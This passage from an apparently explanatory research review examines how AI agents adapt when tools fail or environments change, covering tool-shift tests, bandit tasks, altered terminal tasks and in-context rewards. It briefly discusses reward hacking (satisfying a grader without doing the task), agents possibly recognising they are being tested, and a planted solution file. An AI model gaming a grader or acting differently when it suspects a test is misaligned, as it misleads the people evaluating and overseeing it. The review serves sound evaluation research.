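- In the novel shift, group C works for the first time.
- In the no-shift control, group B goes on working.

After turn 65, the program splits the reversal and novel-shift copies in the same way and runs them to turn 90. Ye ran 16 of these branching trees for each of four models, using Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program.

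The three copies are identical for the first 40 turns, including the agent's choices, and differ only in which tools work from turn 41. If an agent's performance declined just because the session was long, it would decline in the control too. The shift after turn 15 has no such control, because every run goes through it.

### Target share and set-shifting accuracy

Ye divides each run after turn 15 into windows of 25 turns. The target share *s* of a window is the fraction of slot-search calls that go to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the shares of all the windows in a run:

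Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Suppose an agent calls one tool from group A and one from group B on every turn from turn 16 to turn 65. If B works in the first window and A in the second, the agent finds a slot on every turn, but its target share is 0.5 in both windows and its Φ is 0.25. GPT-5.5 came close to this on the reversal path, with a target share of 0.52 in the final window and a Φ of 0.27.

Because Φ multiplies the shares, an agent that never leaves group A can't score well just because A starts working again. Its share is 1 when A returns, but its share of 0 while B was working makes Φ zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a similar pattern when Ye repeated the test in another agent program, pi, with four runs per model. Its share was 0.81 while A worked, 0.20 while B worked, 0.20 while C worked, and 0.89 when A returned, which would look like a successful reversal if only the last window were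 scored.

Two further measures describe how an agent departs from the target. The completion rate is the fraction of turns on which the agent calls at least one working search tool, uses the required supporting tools and avoids forbidden actions such as sending the email. The single-routine rate, which Ye uses to measure rigidity, is the fraction of windows in which the agent calls the same set of groups every time it searches. An agent that tried the old group once after a shift and then settled on the new one would not count as having a single routine, because its first turn would differ from the rest.

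### Results with and without a shift

The table shows the results up to turn 65.

| Model | Φ, no shift | Φ, reversal | Φ, novel shift | Completion, no shift | Completion, reversal | Completion, novel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
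| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 100% | 99% | 60% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy was 0.82 when group B kept working, but about half that after either kind of shift. The copies have the same history, so the difference must be due to either the shift or chance, and Ye's permutation tests make chance unlikely (p < 0.001 for both shifts).

An agent can perseverate with group B only if it has first settled on B, so not all of DeepSeek's failures were perseveration. Ye counts an agent as settled if at least 80% of its search calls went to B over turns 36 to 40, and DeepSeek met this criterion in 12 of 16 runs. In those runs, whenever it failed to use C after the novel shift, it went back to B, which is a perseverative error in the card-sorting sense.

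In another run, DeepSeek had used only group A tools since the start and had never adapted to the first shift. On turn 41 it called two tools from A, noted "All failed", took a meeting time from the time-zone tool, drafted the email and stopped. It repeated this routine for the rest of the window. Every search call had failed, so the feedback was consistent enough to learn from, whereas in reversal learning it might be too noisy.

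The time-zone tool makes this failure harder to interpret. It listed possible meeting times, so the agent could write a plausible email without a working search tool. Ye's program marked the turn as incomplete, but the agent saw only whether its calls succeeded. If the broken tools barely affected the email, the agent had little reason to look for other tools. Removing the meeting times from the time-zone tool's output would give the agent a reason to look for them.

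In one run, MiMo-V2.5 had been making three search calls per turn, using groups A and B. On turn 41, when C became the working group, it made eight calls, all to A and B. It clearly reacted to the failures, but it tried only tools it already knew.

The control also shows that the reversal doesn't explain MiMo's low accuracy, which was 0.31 with the reversal and 0.22 without it. MiMo had never consistently switched to B, and it sent 82% of its search calls to A once A worked again. GPT-5.5's accuracy was also low, but it was almost the same with and without the reversal, so the reversal can't explain that either.

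Names and descriptions don't seem to explain why agents did worst with group C. When Ye reassigned the three physical groups to different roles in a small number of GPT-5.5 runs, whichever group was new still had the lowest target share.

### Rigidity or hedging

After the novel shift, GPT-5.5 sent only 25% of its search calls to the group of tools that worked, yet it completed 87% of turns. It usually called the right tools along with others that no longer worked. It kept to a single routine in 9% of windows, compared with 50% for DeepSeek, so it wasn't rigid in Ye's sense.

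Calling several tools may be sensible if any of them can fail without notice, particularly when extra calls have no downside. In this test they have almost none. A turn that mixes working and broken groups still counts as complete, and extra calls bring no penalty from the tools or the user. The only thing discouraging them is an instruction in the default system prompt to be "targeted and efficient". In ordinary use, extra calls would take time and could exceed a service's limits.

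Still, the agent doesn't need to hedge on every turn when feedback is this reliable. It could call the last tool that worked and try others only if that one failed. GPT-5.5's hedging was also incomplete. On the path where A returned after turn 40 and C first worked after turn 65, its completion rate fell to 69% because it called no tool from C on 31% of turns.

The target share doesn't measure the order of calls, so it can't show whether an agent was hedging. An agent that hedges by calling a broken tool and a working one together gets the same share as one that tries the broken tool first on every turn and then switches to the working one. The second agent is repeating a mistake, even though it completes the task.

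Another experiment supports hedging as an explanation for GPT-5.5. Ye described the same cloud-storage tools either as complementary parts of one service or as rival providers of the same information. GPT-5.5 called all five tool groups on every turn under the first description and an average of 1.15 under the second. Across four models and two tasks, agents called fewer groups per turn under the "rival" description in 53 of 64 matched pairs. The number of groups they called therefore depended on how the tools appeared to be related, which the neutral descriptions in the scheduling task left unclear.

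Claude Opus 4.8 also narrowed its choices in some circumstances. Over six runs, it completed 99% of turns after a novel shift, with a target share of only 0.34. But when A later returned, it sent 97% of its search calls to A.

Stating a penalty for failed calls in the prompt would test the explanation directly. An agent that was hedging because failed calls had no penalty should stop calling the broken groups, while one stuck in a routine would keep calling them.

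Ye tested whether clearer failure messages would help. The new message said that a tool was temporarily unavailable, and the test used a path where the working group went from A to B to C and back to A. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.05, compared with 0.06 under the bare message, and DeepSeek's also barely changed. These results come from only five and four runs, and the word "temporarily" gives an agent some reason to try the tool again.

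### A prompt that supplies the strategy

Ye then added a policy to the system prompt that told the agent to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. The table averages accuracy over all nine endpoints, three at turn 65 and six at turn 90. "Missed the new group" is the fraction of turns after a novel shift on which the agent called no working search tool.

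| Model | Φ, default prompt | Φ, policy prompt | Missed the new group, default | Missed the new group, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |

GPT-5.5's score of 0.86 is about as high as we could expect from a sensible agent. Even an ideal agent must make at least one failed call to discover a shift. If it makes one search call per turn and tries the other two groups in random order after a failure, its share is 25/26 or 25/27 in a window that follows a shift. Multiplying these shares along each path and averaging over the nine endpoints gives about 0.87.

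The rise from 0.14 to 0.86 nevertheless overstates how much better GPT-5.5 became at adapting. The model was already completing most turns, and the instruction not to mix groups removes the extra calls that had lowered its score. Ye tested the policy's three instructions only together. Testing the instruction against mixing on its own would show how much of the rise it accounts for. The fall in missed turns is better evidence of improvement, especially for DeepSeek, because extra calls don't affect that measure.

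Whether this counts as adaptation or instruction-following depends on what the prompt leaves for the agent to do. The policy does not specify when a shift has happened or which group works. In one DeepSeek run, the agent had been calling only group B before turn 41. It then tried B, A and C in that order, found that C worked, and used only C for at least the next nine turns. Copying its earlier actions would have kept it on B. Its choices depended on the results of its calls, so the network with this prompt does adapt to the shift.

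Ye supplied the switching strategy, which is the best one for a test with perfectly reliable feedback. The result shows that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek can carry out the strategy, not that they would come up with it themselves. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability random in future work, which would help distinguish these two abilities. If a good tool failed one time in five, an agent that followed the policy literally would abandon it after every chance failure, while one that understood the policy's purpose would wait for several failures.

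MiMo's result has several possible explanations, including trouble following the policy over a long session. Ye notes that the two models that improved most also rank higher on a general capability index, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Whether the agents knew it was a test

An agent that realises it is in an experiment may score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its tools. If it recognises a disguised card-sorting test, it may expect a hidden change and switch sooner. It may also not bother to find a working tool if it decides that the meetings are fictional.

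Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for words associated with benchmarks and experiments. Explicit references to a test appeared in none of DeepSeek's 35,095 pieces of reasoning and in 37 of MiMo's 44,240, spread over 8 of 273 episodes. Milder remarks that a tool's results were mocked or simulated appeared in 0.01% of DeepSeek's reasoning and 0.31% of MiMo's.

These figures make it unlikely that either model often reasoned openly about being tested, but they are less informative about suspicions the models did not write down. DeepSeek's reasoning often consists of fragments such as "Done", which are unlikely to reveal a suspicion. Ye gives no figures for GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so the audit doesn't cover the model with the largest response to the policy prompt. The setting is also artificial in some ways, with dozens of nearly identical requests and whole groups of tools that fail at once.

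Changing what the agent believes would be a stronger check than searching its reasoning. The experimenter could tell some agents that the session is a test with simulated tools, without mentioning that the tools' reliability may change. If those agents behaved like the rest, awareness of being tested would be a less likely explanation for the results.

### Bandits, where reward is the only guide

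A bandit task leaves out the emails, time zones and tool descriptions. The model just chooses between two options and sees whether each choice was rewarded. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 look for gold on planet X or planet Y. Each model played 200 games of 100 trials in every condition and answered with a single character, so it couldn't reason in writing.

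In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. At the lowest sampling temperature, which makes outputs least random, the models chose one planet on at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of games. They almost always started with planet X, and an early success there made them more likely to stay. After a failure, DeepSeek and Gemini switched only 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 9% of the time. In the other condition, one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. The models chose the better planet on 95% to 98% of trials.

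Wang and colleagues describe this behaviour as rigid, but it reduced the models' rewards very little. When both planets give rewards at the same rate, any sequence of choices has the same expected reward. When one planet gives a reward 75% of the time, the best policy after finding it is to ignore occasional failures. Gemini averaged 74.2 successes in that condition, against an expected 75 for always choosing the better planet. The reward rates never changed, so the experiment shows that the models explored little, but it doesn't test whether they would have adapted to a reversal.

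More random sampling did not produce useful exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini switched after 51% of failures when one planet was better, but it also switched after 32% of successes, and its average fell to 50.1.

Another experiment did include a reversal. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1-70B that Marcel Binz and others fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They ran it 32 times on a bandit task where one option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. After trial 50, the two reward probabilities swapped. The context contained Centaur's own choices and their results, as it would for an agent.

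After the swap, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better option, and its runs varied widely. In some runs, it chose the original option on every trial after the first few, even after the swap. In others, it chose each option about half the time, apparently regardless of reward. The original Llama model reversed more clearly, even though Centaur's training data included a similar reversal task.

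Yet Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice in a record produced by a standard learning algorithm. Testing a model on someone else's record can conceal a complete failure to adapt, because the model can predict choices successfully by completing patterns. Suppose a player chooses one option for 50 trials and the other for the next 50. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials that have a previous choice, missing only the switch. If the same program has to play, it repeats its own first choice forever.

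Every run in this experiment included the reversal, so Centaur's weak shift could partly reflect choices becoming more random as the game went on. Runs with unchanged payoffs would show whether this happened, as Ye's no-shift control does for tools. Changing the rewards shown in the context, as experiments with flipped reward labels do, would test more directly whether the model uses those rewards.

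Averages can also mislead when runs differ this much. If half the runs switch completely and half never switch, the average is the same as if the model had partly adapted in every run. DeepSeek's tool choices had a similar split. On the path where C first worked after turn 65, DeepSeek's average target share with the default prompt included 9 of 16 runs with a share of 0.2 or less. With the policy prompt, no run was that low.

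## Terminal tasks altered to break a successful strategy

Ye knew in advance which tools the agent would need, so he could switch them off. This is harder with agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer, because most tasks there can be solved in many ways. Disabling one command has no effect on an agent that planned to use another. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a strategy that has already worked. Its program, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), identifies a condition the strategy relied on, such as a writable directory, and changes the environment so that the condition no longer holds. The goal and the standard for success stay the same.

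### A change defined relative to a strategy

A terminal task consists of an instruction, an environment and a grader, which is a script that checks the result. A successful trajectory usually depends on facts about the environment that the instruction doesn't guarantee. AGNI changes the environment so that one of these facts is false. The same change can therefore seriously hinder one strategy and be irrelevant to another. Starting from a known strategy helps avoid changes that the agent has no reason to respond to.

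In one task, the agent must create an archive containing exactly two files, `app.log` and `error.log`, and then extract `error.log`. The usual `tar` command works in the original version. In the altered version, the `TAR_OPTIONS` setting makes `tar` add `raw/` before each filename, so extracting `error.log` by its expected name fails. In two runs, GPT-5.4-mini got this error and saw the unexpected prefix. In one, it suspected an inherited setting, cleared it, rebuilt the archive, checked the names and passed all four tests. In the other, it recognised that the names were wrong but repeated the same command and stopped, failing three tests.

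The setting applies from the first command, unlike text-game rules that change partway through. The agent has never seen `tar` behave normally in this episode, so its expectation of normal behavior must come from training. If it keeps repeating the command, it is perseverating on a habit from training.

### What each validation step rules out

GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs a language model. It attempts the original task eight times, lists the assumptions behind its attempts, proposes changes and implements them. The assumptions cover what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do and how the environment responds. AGNI keeps an altered task only if it meets these requirements:

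| Requirement | Confound removed |
|---|---|
| At least one of GPT-5.5's eight attempts passes the original task | The score is already zero, so no change could lower it |
| A reference solution adapted to the change passes | The change has made the task impossible |
| The original reference solution fails | The change doesn't affect the known strategy |
| At least one of eight new attempts by GPT-5.5 passes the altered task | Only someone who already knew of the change could solve it |
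| Every successful new attempt shows the agent dealing with the change | Agents succeed by a route that avoids the change |
| No new attempt shows reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task | A pass reflects a loophole in the grader |

The adapted solution comes from a model that knows about the change, so it proves only that a solution exists. The new attempts are stronger evidence, because the solver receives the original instruction and has to discover the change. AGNI also rejects a task if the agent tried to cheat and failed.

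GPT-5.5 judges whether the last two requirements are met by reading trajectories from its own attempts only, so another model might find a way around the change. Singh and colleagues checked for this in the seven models they tested. Between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on altered tasks used the changed component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it. They report no similar figure for reward hacking by the other six models.

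The two versions of a task sometimes differ in more than the targeted change. In a task about recovering lost edits with Git, a program that records a project's history, the altered version also simplifies that history and adds a named pointer to the lost edits. These extra differences could make the task easier and hide part of the targeted change's effect.

### The adaptation gap and the disclosed change

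Singh and colleagues compare pass rates on the original task (P_base), the altered task (P_novel) and a disclosed version (P_disc). The disclosed version adds a short note to the instruction that describes the change but not how to deal with it. For the archive task, such a note could mention the added prefix but not suggest clearing `TAR_OPTIONS`. They define three quantities:

Adaptation gap: Δ_adapt = P_base − P_novel

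Disclosure gain: Δ_disc = P_disc − P_novel

Recovery fraction: ρ_rec = Δ_disc / Δ_adapt

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also measures robustness as the performance gap between ideal and perturbed versions of the same tasks. AGNI adds the disclosed version.

The evaluation used 140 task pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted every task five times. The table gives each adaptation gap in percentage points, followed in brackets by the pass rates on the original and altered tasks. Because of rounding, a few gaps differ by 0.1 points from the difference between the two pass rates shown.

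| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
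| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

GPT-5.5's adaptation gap on Endless Terminals is 97.0 − 74.5 = 22.5 points. On those tasks, the models' recovery fractions, the share of the gap they recovered when told of the change, ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% and averaged 71.7%. For GPT-5.5, a recovery fraction in that range would mean a disclosure gain of 13.3 to 18.5 points, which would raise its pass rate to about 88% to 93%.

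Disclosing the change to the agent helps address the objection Wu and colleagues faced over base 9 arithmetic, that an altered task may simply be harder. Failures that persist after disclosure account for a little over a quarter of the gap on average. They can't be due to ignorance of the change, so the agent must either have found the altered task harder or failed to use what it knew.

The recovered part is harder to attribute to discovery alone. A note about one oddity may also make the agent generally more careful, and it lets the agent plan before using any of its 32 turns. A vaguer note, saying only that something in the environment is unusual, would show how much of the gain comes from being alert.

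### Base competence and the choice of tasks

A model can't lose more percentage points than its original pass rate, so a weak model can have a small gap without adapting well. On TB-Lite, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 have almost equal gaps of 21.5 and 22.1 points, but GPT-5.5 lost 23% of its original pass rate and Mistral-Large-3 lost 68%. Dividing the gap by the original pass rate also changes how the test sets rank, with average relative losses of 37% on Endless Terminals, 41% on TB-Lite and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.

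Singh and colleagues emphasise that success on the original tasks does not reliably predict success on the altered ones. In their first example, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but finished more than 12 points behind both on the altered versions. However, they had used GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model to sort candidate tasks by difficulty and by how much the change lowered the score, and then sampled from each category. If this gave extra weight to changes that GPT-5.4-mini handled badly, it would have exaggerated that model's gap.

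Their other example avoids this problem because it compares two models that were not used to select the tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Grok-4.20 on the original tasks (78.6% to 71.9%) but lower on the altered ones (29.4% to 35.5%).

The average gaps depend partly on the mix of mild and severe changes chosen for the sample, so they don't estimate how often ordinary software changes would defeat an agent.

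### GPT-5.5 as builder, filter and contestant

Models tend to do well on tests they have made themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for translation and then scored the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in mathematics and language tests and attributed most of it to wrong answer keys, because a model taking its own test is likely to repeat the mistakes it made in the key. AGNI largely avoids that source of bias, since a script does the grading and GPT-5.5 is not allowed to change what the script requires.

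Selection is a more serious concern. An altered task was kept only if GPT-5.5 solved it at least once in eight attempts. A task it solves half the time would almost certainly pass this filter, but one it solves 5% of the time would pass with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34. The filter therefore removes many tasks that are nearly beyond GPT-5.5, while keeping tasks that are beyond the other models. The changes target GPT-5.5's own assumptions, which could bias the results in the other direction, but this effect is probably small given how often the other models used the changed components.

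The results on Endless Terminals suggest that any net advantage for GPT-5.5 was modest. Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about as many altered tasks as GPT-5.5 and had smaller gaps. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 had both the highest pass rate on altered tasks and the smallest gap, and selection may have contributed to that. Rebuilding the test with Kimi-2.6 in all of GPT-5.5's roles would allow the bias to be estimated directly.

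### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

To find out where agents go wrong on altered tasks, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the trajectories from Endless Terminals. An agent "recognises" a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, "diagnoses" it when it identifies the changed condition well enough to fix the problem, and "revises" when it overcomes the obstacle with a new method.

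GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change in almost the same share of runs, 80.6% and 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. Grok-4.20 also perseverated more, often after noticing that something was wrong. It repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one repeat, Grok-4.20's next step was another repeat 45% of the time.

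Some changes are easier to misread because they produce no error message. In one task, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". The altered files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious but repeated its searches and reported that the words were absent. In another run, GPT-5.4-mini examined the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

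The stage figures warrant more caution than the pass rates. GPT-5.5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors', and it had access to both the description of the change and the grader's verdict. The definition of revision also requires the new method to work, so revision partly tracks success. The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning, with GPT-5.5 at high effort and Grok-4.20 in a non-reasoning mode. Raising effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, although Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

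*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents often fail to use what they see. The experimenters placed a complete solution in the agent's working directory, in a file called `solution.sh`. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, three models came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. The experimenters detected this use by searching the agents' commands for the file's name, so they needed no model as judge.

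An agent might ignore a planted solution because it already has a workable plan or regards using the file as cheating, rather than because it failed to adapt. Distinguishing inability from unwillingness requires separate experiments. In AGNI's tasks, the agent's first plan usually fails, so it has a stronger reason to act on what it has seen.

### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues next tested whether training could improve adaptation. They used AGNI to alter 4,000 Endless Terminals tasks and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on different mixtures of original and altered tasks. The main training method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Another method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. In the "unpaired" mixture, the original and altered tasks came from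 different sets, while the "paired" mixture contained both versions of each task.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Share of base rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, unpaired mixture | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired mixture | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
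| GRPO, paired mixture, labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that ordinary training improves performance without closing the gap between original and altered tasks. ECHO looks better in the last column, which divides the pass rate on altered tasks by the pass rate on original ones. Its gap is larger than the untrained model's because its pass rate on the original tasks rose so much, but its ratio is nearly twice as high. GRPO on original tasks has the same ratio as the untrained model.

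Adding altered tasks to training, with the same method and the same number of training tasks, raised the pass rate on altered tasks from 11.1% to between 27.6% and 29.5%. The pass rate on the original tasks barely changed. The paired and unpaired results are too close to show that seeing both versions of a task matters.

The last row comes from a model that had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Its prompt explained when each was appropriate, so it supplied part of the strategy, as Ye's policy prompt did. The labels alone are poor evidence of adaptation. When the experimenters added a reward for trying new fixes after a failure and a "diagnose" or "revise" label, the model used those labels soon after a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But its share of failed commands rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its pass rate on altered tasks fell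 to 25.1%.

### Learning to adapt or learning a set of repairs

The trained models may have learned a set of repairs, such as checking permissions or looking for a stray setting. The results can rule this out only if the test changes were different enough from the training changes. The test tasks were new, but the same program had altered them, using GPT-5.5 with the same instructions. Those instructions include ten example patterns, among them look-alike files, missing tools, altered permissions and changed encodings, with a direction to treat them as examples and vary the mechanisms. However, the experimenters did not exclude any kind of change from training, so a model could meet a familiar fault in a new task.

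TB-Lite's tasks come from another source, though AGNI altered these too. With the paired mixture, the pass rate on them rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 2.9% to 5.5%. Scores this low provide little evidence about transfer.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefits of such training were partly specific to the kind of change. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools by imitating correct examples, then added one kind of disturbance at a time to the training data. Adding unexpected feedback reduced the loss of accuracy from 45.3 points to 3.2 when a tool redirected the agent to another tool, but only from 28.0 to 27.0 when tools had to run in the opposite order. Only training on unrecoverable errors taught the model to give up when a necessary tool had failed, raising its refusal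 rate from 0.2% to 99.2%.

However, training with reworded tool names and descriptions also helped with reversed order, reducing the loss to 10.6 points. Lv and colleagues suggest that this training made the model pay attention to what the descriptions meant.

An agent with a repertoire of repairs can still be adapting, because it has to work out which fault it faces and choose a repair that fits. A model that does this across many faults is well beyond the thermostat with one extra switch, but it may be unable to handle a fault outside its repertoire. AGNI's emphasis on realism makes this weakness harder to detect, because familiar faults are the ones whose fixes are most likely to appear in manuals and forum posts in the training text. When GPT-5.5 rated how plausible AGNI's changes were, 72% scored at least 4 out of 5, meaning that practitioners would recognise them.

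AGNI already labels every change by type, so the experimenters could leave one type out of training, such as changes to text encoding, and test the model on that type alone. They could also invent faults that no real system has, as Ye did with his interchangeable tools, though this would make the tasks somewhat less realistic.

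## In-context reinforcement learning with true, flipped and missing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights, as when Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on altered terminal tasks. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and puts the rewards in the prompt. A program records each attempt at a task and its reward, and the model reads this record before trying again.

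If the attempts get better, the model may be adapting by using the rewards to decide which attempts to build on. Or it may be imitating the record in a way that would work just as well if the rewards were false or missing. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the rewards in the record while keeping the attempts the same.

### A growing record of attempts and rewards

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, use a simple form of the procedure:

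1. The model reads a task and writes an attempt.
2. A scorer gives the attempt a numerical reward.
3. The program adds the attempt and its reward to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and tries the same task again.

One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one recorded attempt starts with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13 and earns the top reward of 3. The next step, 13 − 6 = 7, earns 0 because the remaining 7 and 9 can't make 24. A model that uses the rewards should keep the first step and change the second. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24.

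Let q be the task description, τ_i the trajectory of attempt i, and r_i its reward. A function φ writes each pair out as text. Before attempt k, the context is

C_k = φ(τ_1, r_1), φ(τ_2, r_2), …, φ(τ_{k−1}, r_{k−1})

and the model samples its next attempt from the policy

π_θ(τ_k | q, C_k)

The weights θ never change, so any improvement must come from the growth of C_k. The rewards influence the policy if changing them alone changes the distribution of the next attempt.

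### The case that reward drives improvement

Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24 and GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. In one version, the prompt alternated between asking for a completely different answer and asking for one that would earn a higher reward. In another, the model chose between the two.

The procedure was compared with three other ways of using repeated attempts. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best one. Self-Refine has the model criticise its work in words and revise it, and Reflexion has it write down lessons for the next attempt.

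| Method | Game of 24: puzzles solved | ScienceWorld: best return |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Rewards in the prompt, model chooses its aim | 84% | 87 |
| Rewards in the prompt, alternating aims | 90% | 88 |

A puzzle counts as solved if any of 50 attempts succeeded, and the ScienceWorld column shows the average of the best return on each task, out of 100. In creative writing, an automatic judge preferred the method's stories to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to Best-of-N's 94% of the time. Song and colleagues conclude that language models carry out reinforcement learning within the prompt.

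The table alone does not establish this. A model using Best-of-N never sees its earlier attempts, so it may keep producing the same few wrong answers, whereas a model that sees them and is told to try something different will cover more possibilities. The scoring favours this variety because one success in 50 attempts is enough.

Song and colleagues' ablations, which removed parts of the method, are more relevant. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and also when they removed the rewards and always asked for a different answer. However, setting every reward to zero marks even good steps as failures, so it does not test missing rewards. The second ablation also removed the request to improve on earlier attempts, so either omission could explain the fall. Song and colleagues did not test flipped or random rewards.

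They did randomise rewards to study the network's internals. They gave Qwen3-32B prompts containing five earlier responses, each with a randomly chosen reward of 1 or 10, and compared them with prompts in which every reward was 1. They looked at 2,048 attention heads, the components that control which earlier text the network draws on. In 597 of them, attention to a response correlated significantly with its reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The responses were the same in both prompts, so the reward numbers must affect the network's attention. This does not show how much they affect what the model writes.

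### Changing the rewards and keeping the attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested that effect directly. They used ScienceWorld and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A programming attempt is a single action in which the model writes a whole program, and the reward is the fraction of tests that the program passes. There were four kinds of record:

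- **True:** each attempt has its real reward, R(τ_i).
- **Flipped:** each attempt has the reward r_max + r_min − R(τ_i), so the best attempt appears to be the worst.
- **Random:** each attempt has a reward drawn at random from those that occur in the environment.
- **Missing:** the record contains the attempts alone.

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B built up its own record across 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. All four types of record led to better results than independent attempts with no record. On the programming tasks, results with flipped rewards were slightly worse than with true rewards, but still much better than with no record.

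True rewards had no statistically significant advantage over random or missing ones on any benchmark, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, true rewards beat missing rewards by 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0.

The attempts in this experiment also differed between conditions, because the model wrote new ones as it went. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they sampled five attempts at each problem and put the same five in every prompt, changing only the rewards. Six models each tried 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

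| Result with true rewards | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No improvement over independent attempts | 213 |
| Improvement, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 |
| Improvement, and better than both random and flipped rewards | 14 |

Kwon and colleagues call the last group reward-sensitive. Its 14 pairs make up 3.9% of all pairs, but about 10% of the 147 pairs that improved. The second percentage excludes the 213 pairs that did not improve, since they had no improvement that rewards could explain.

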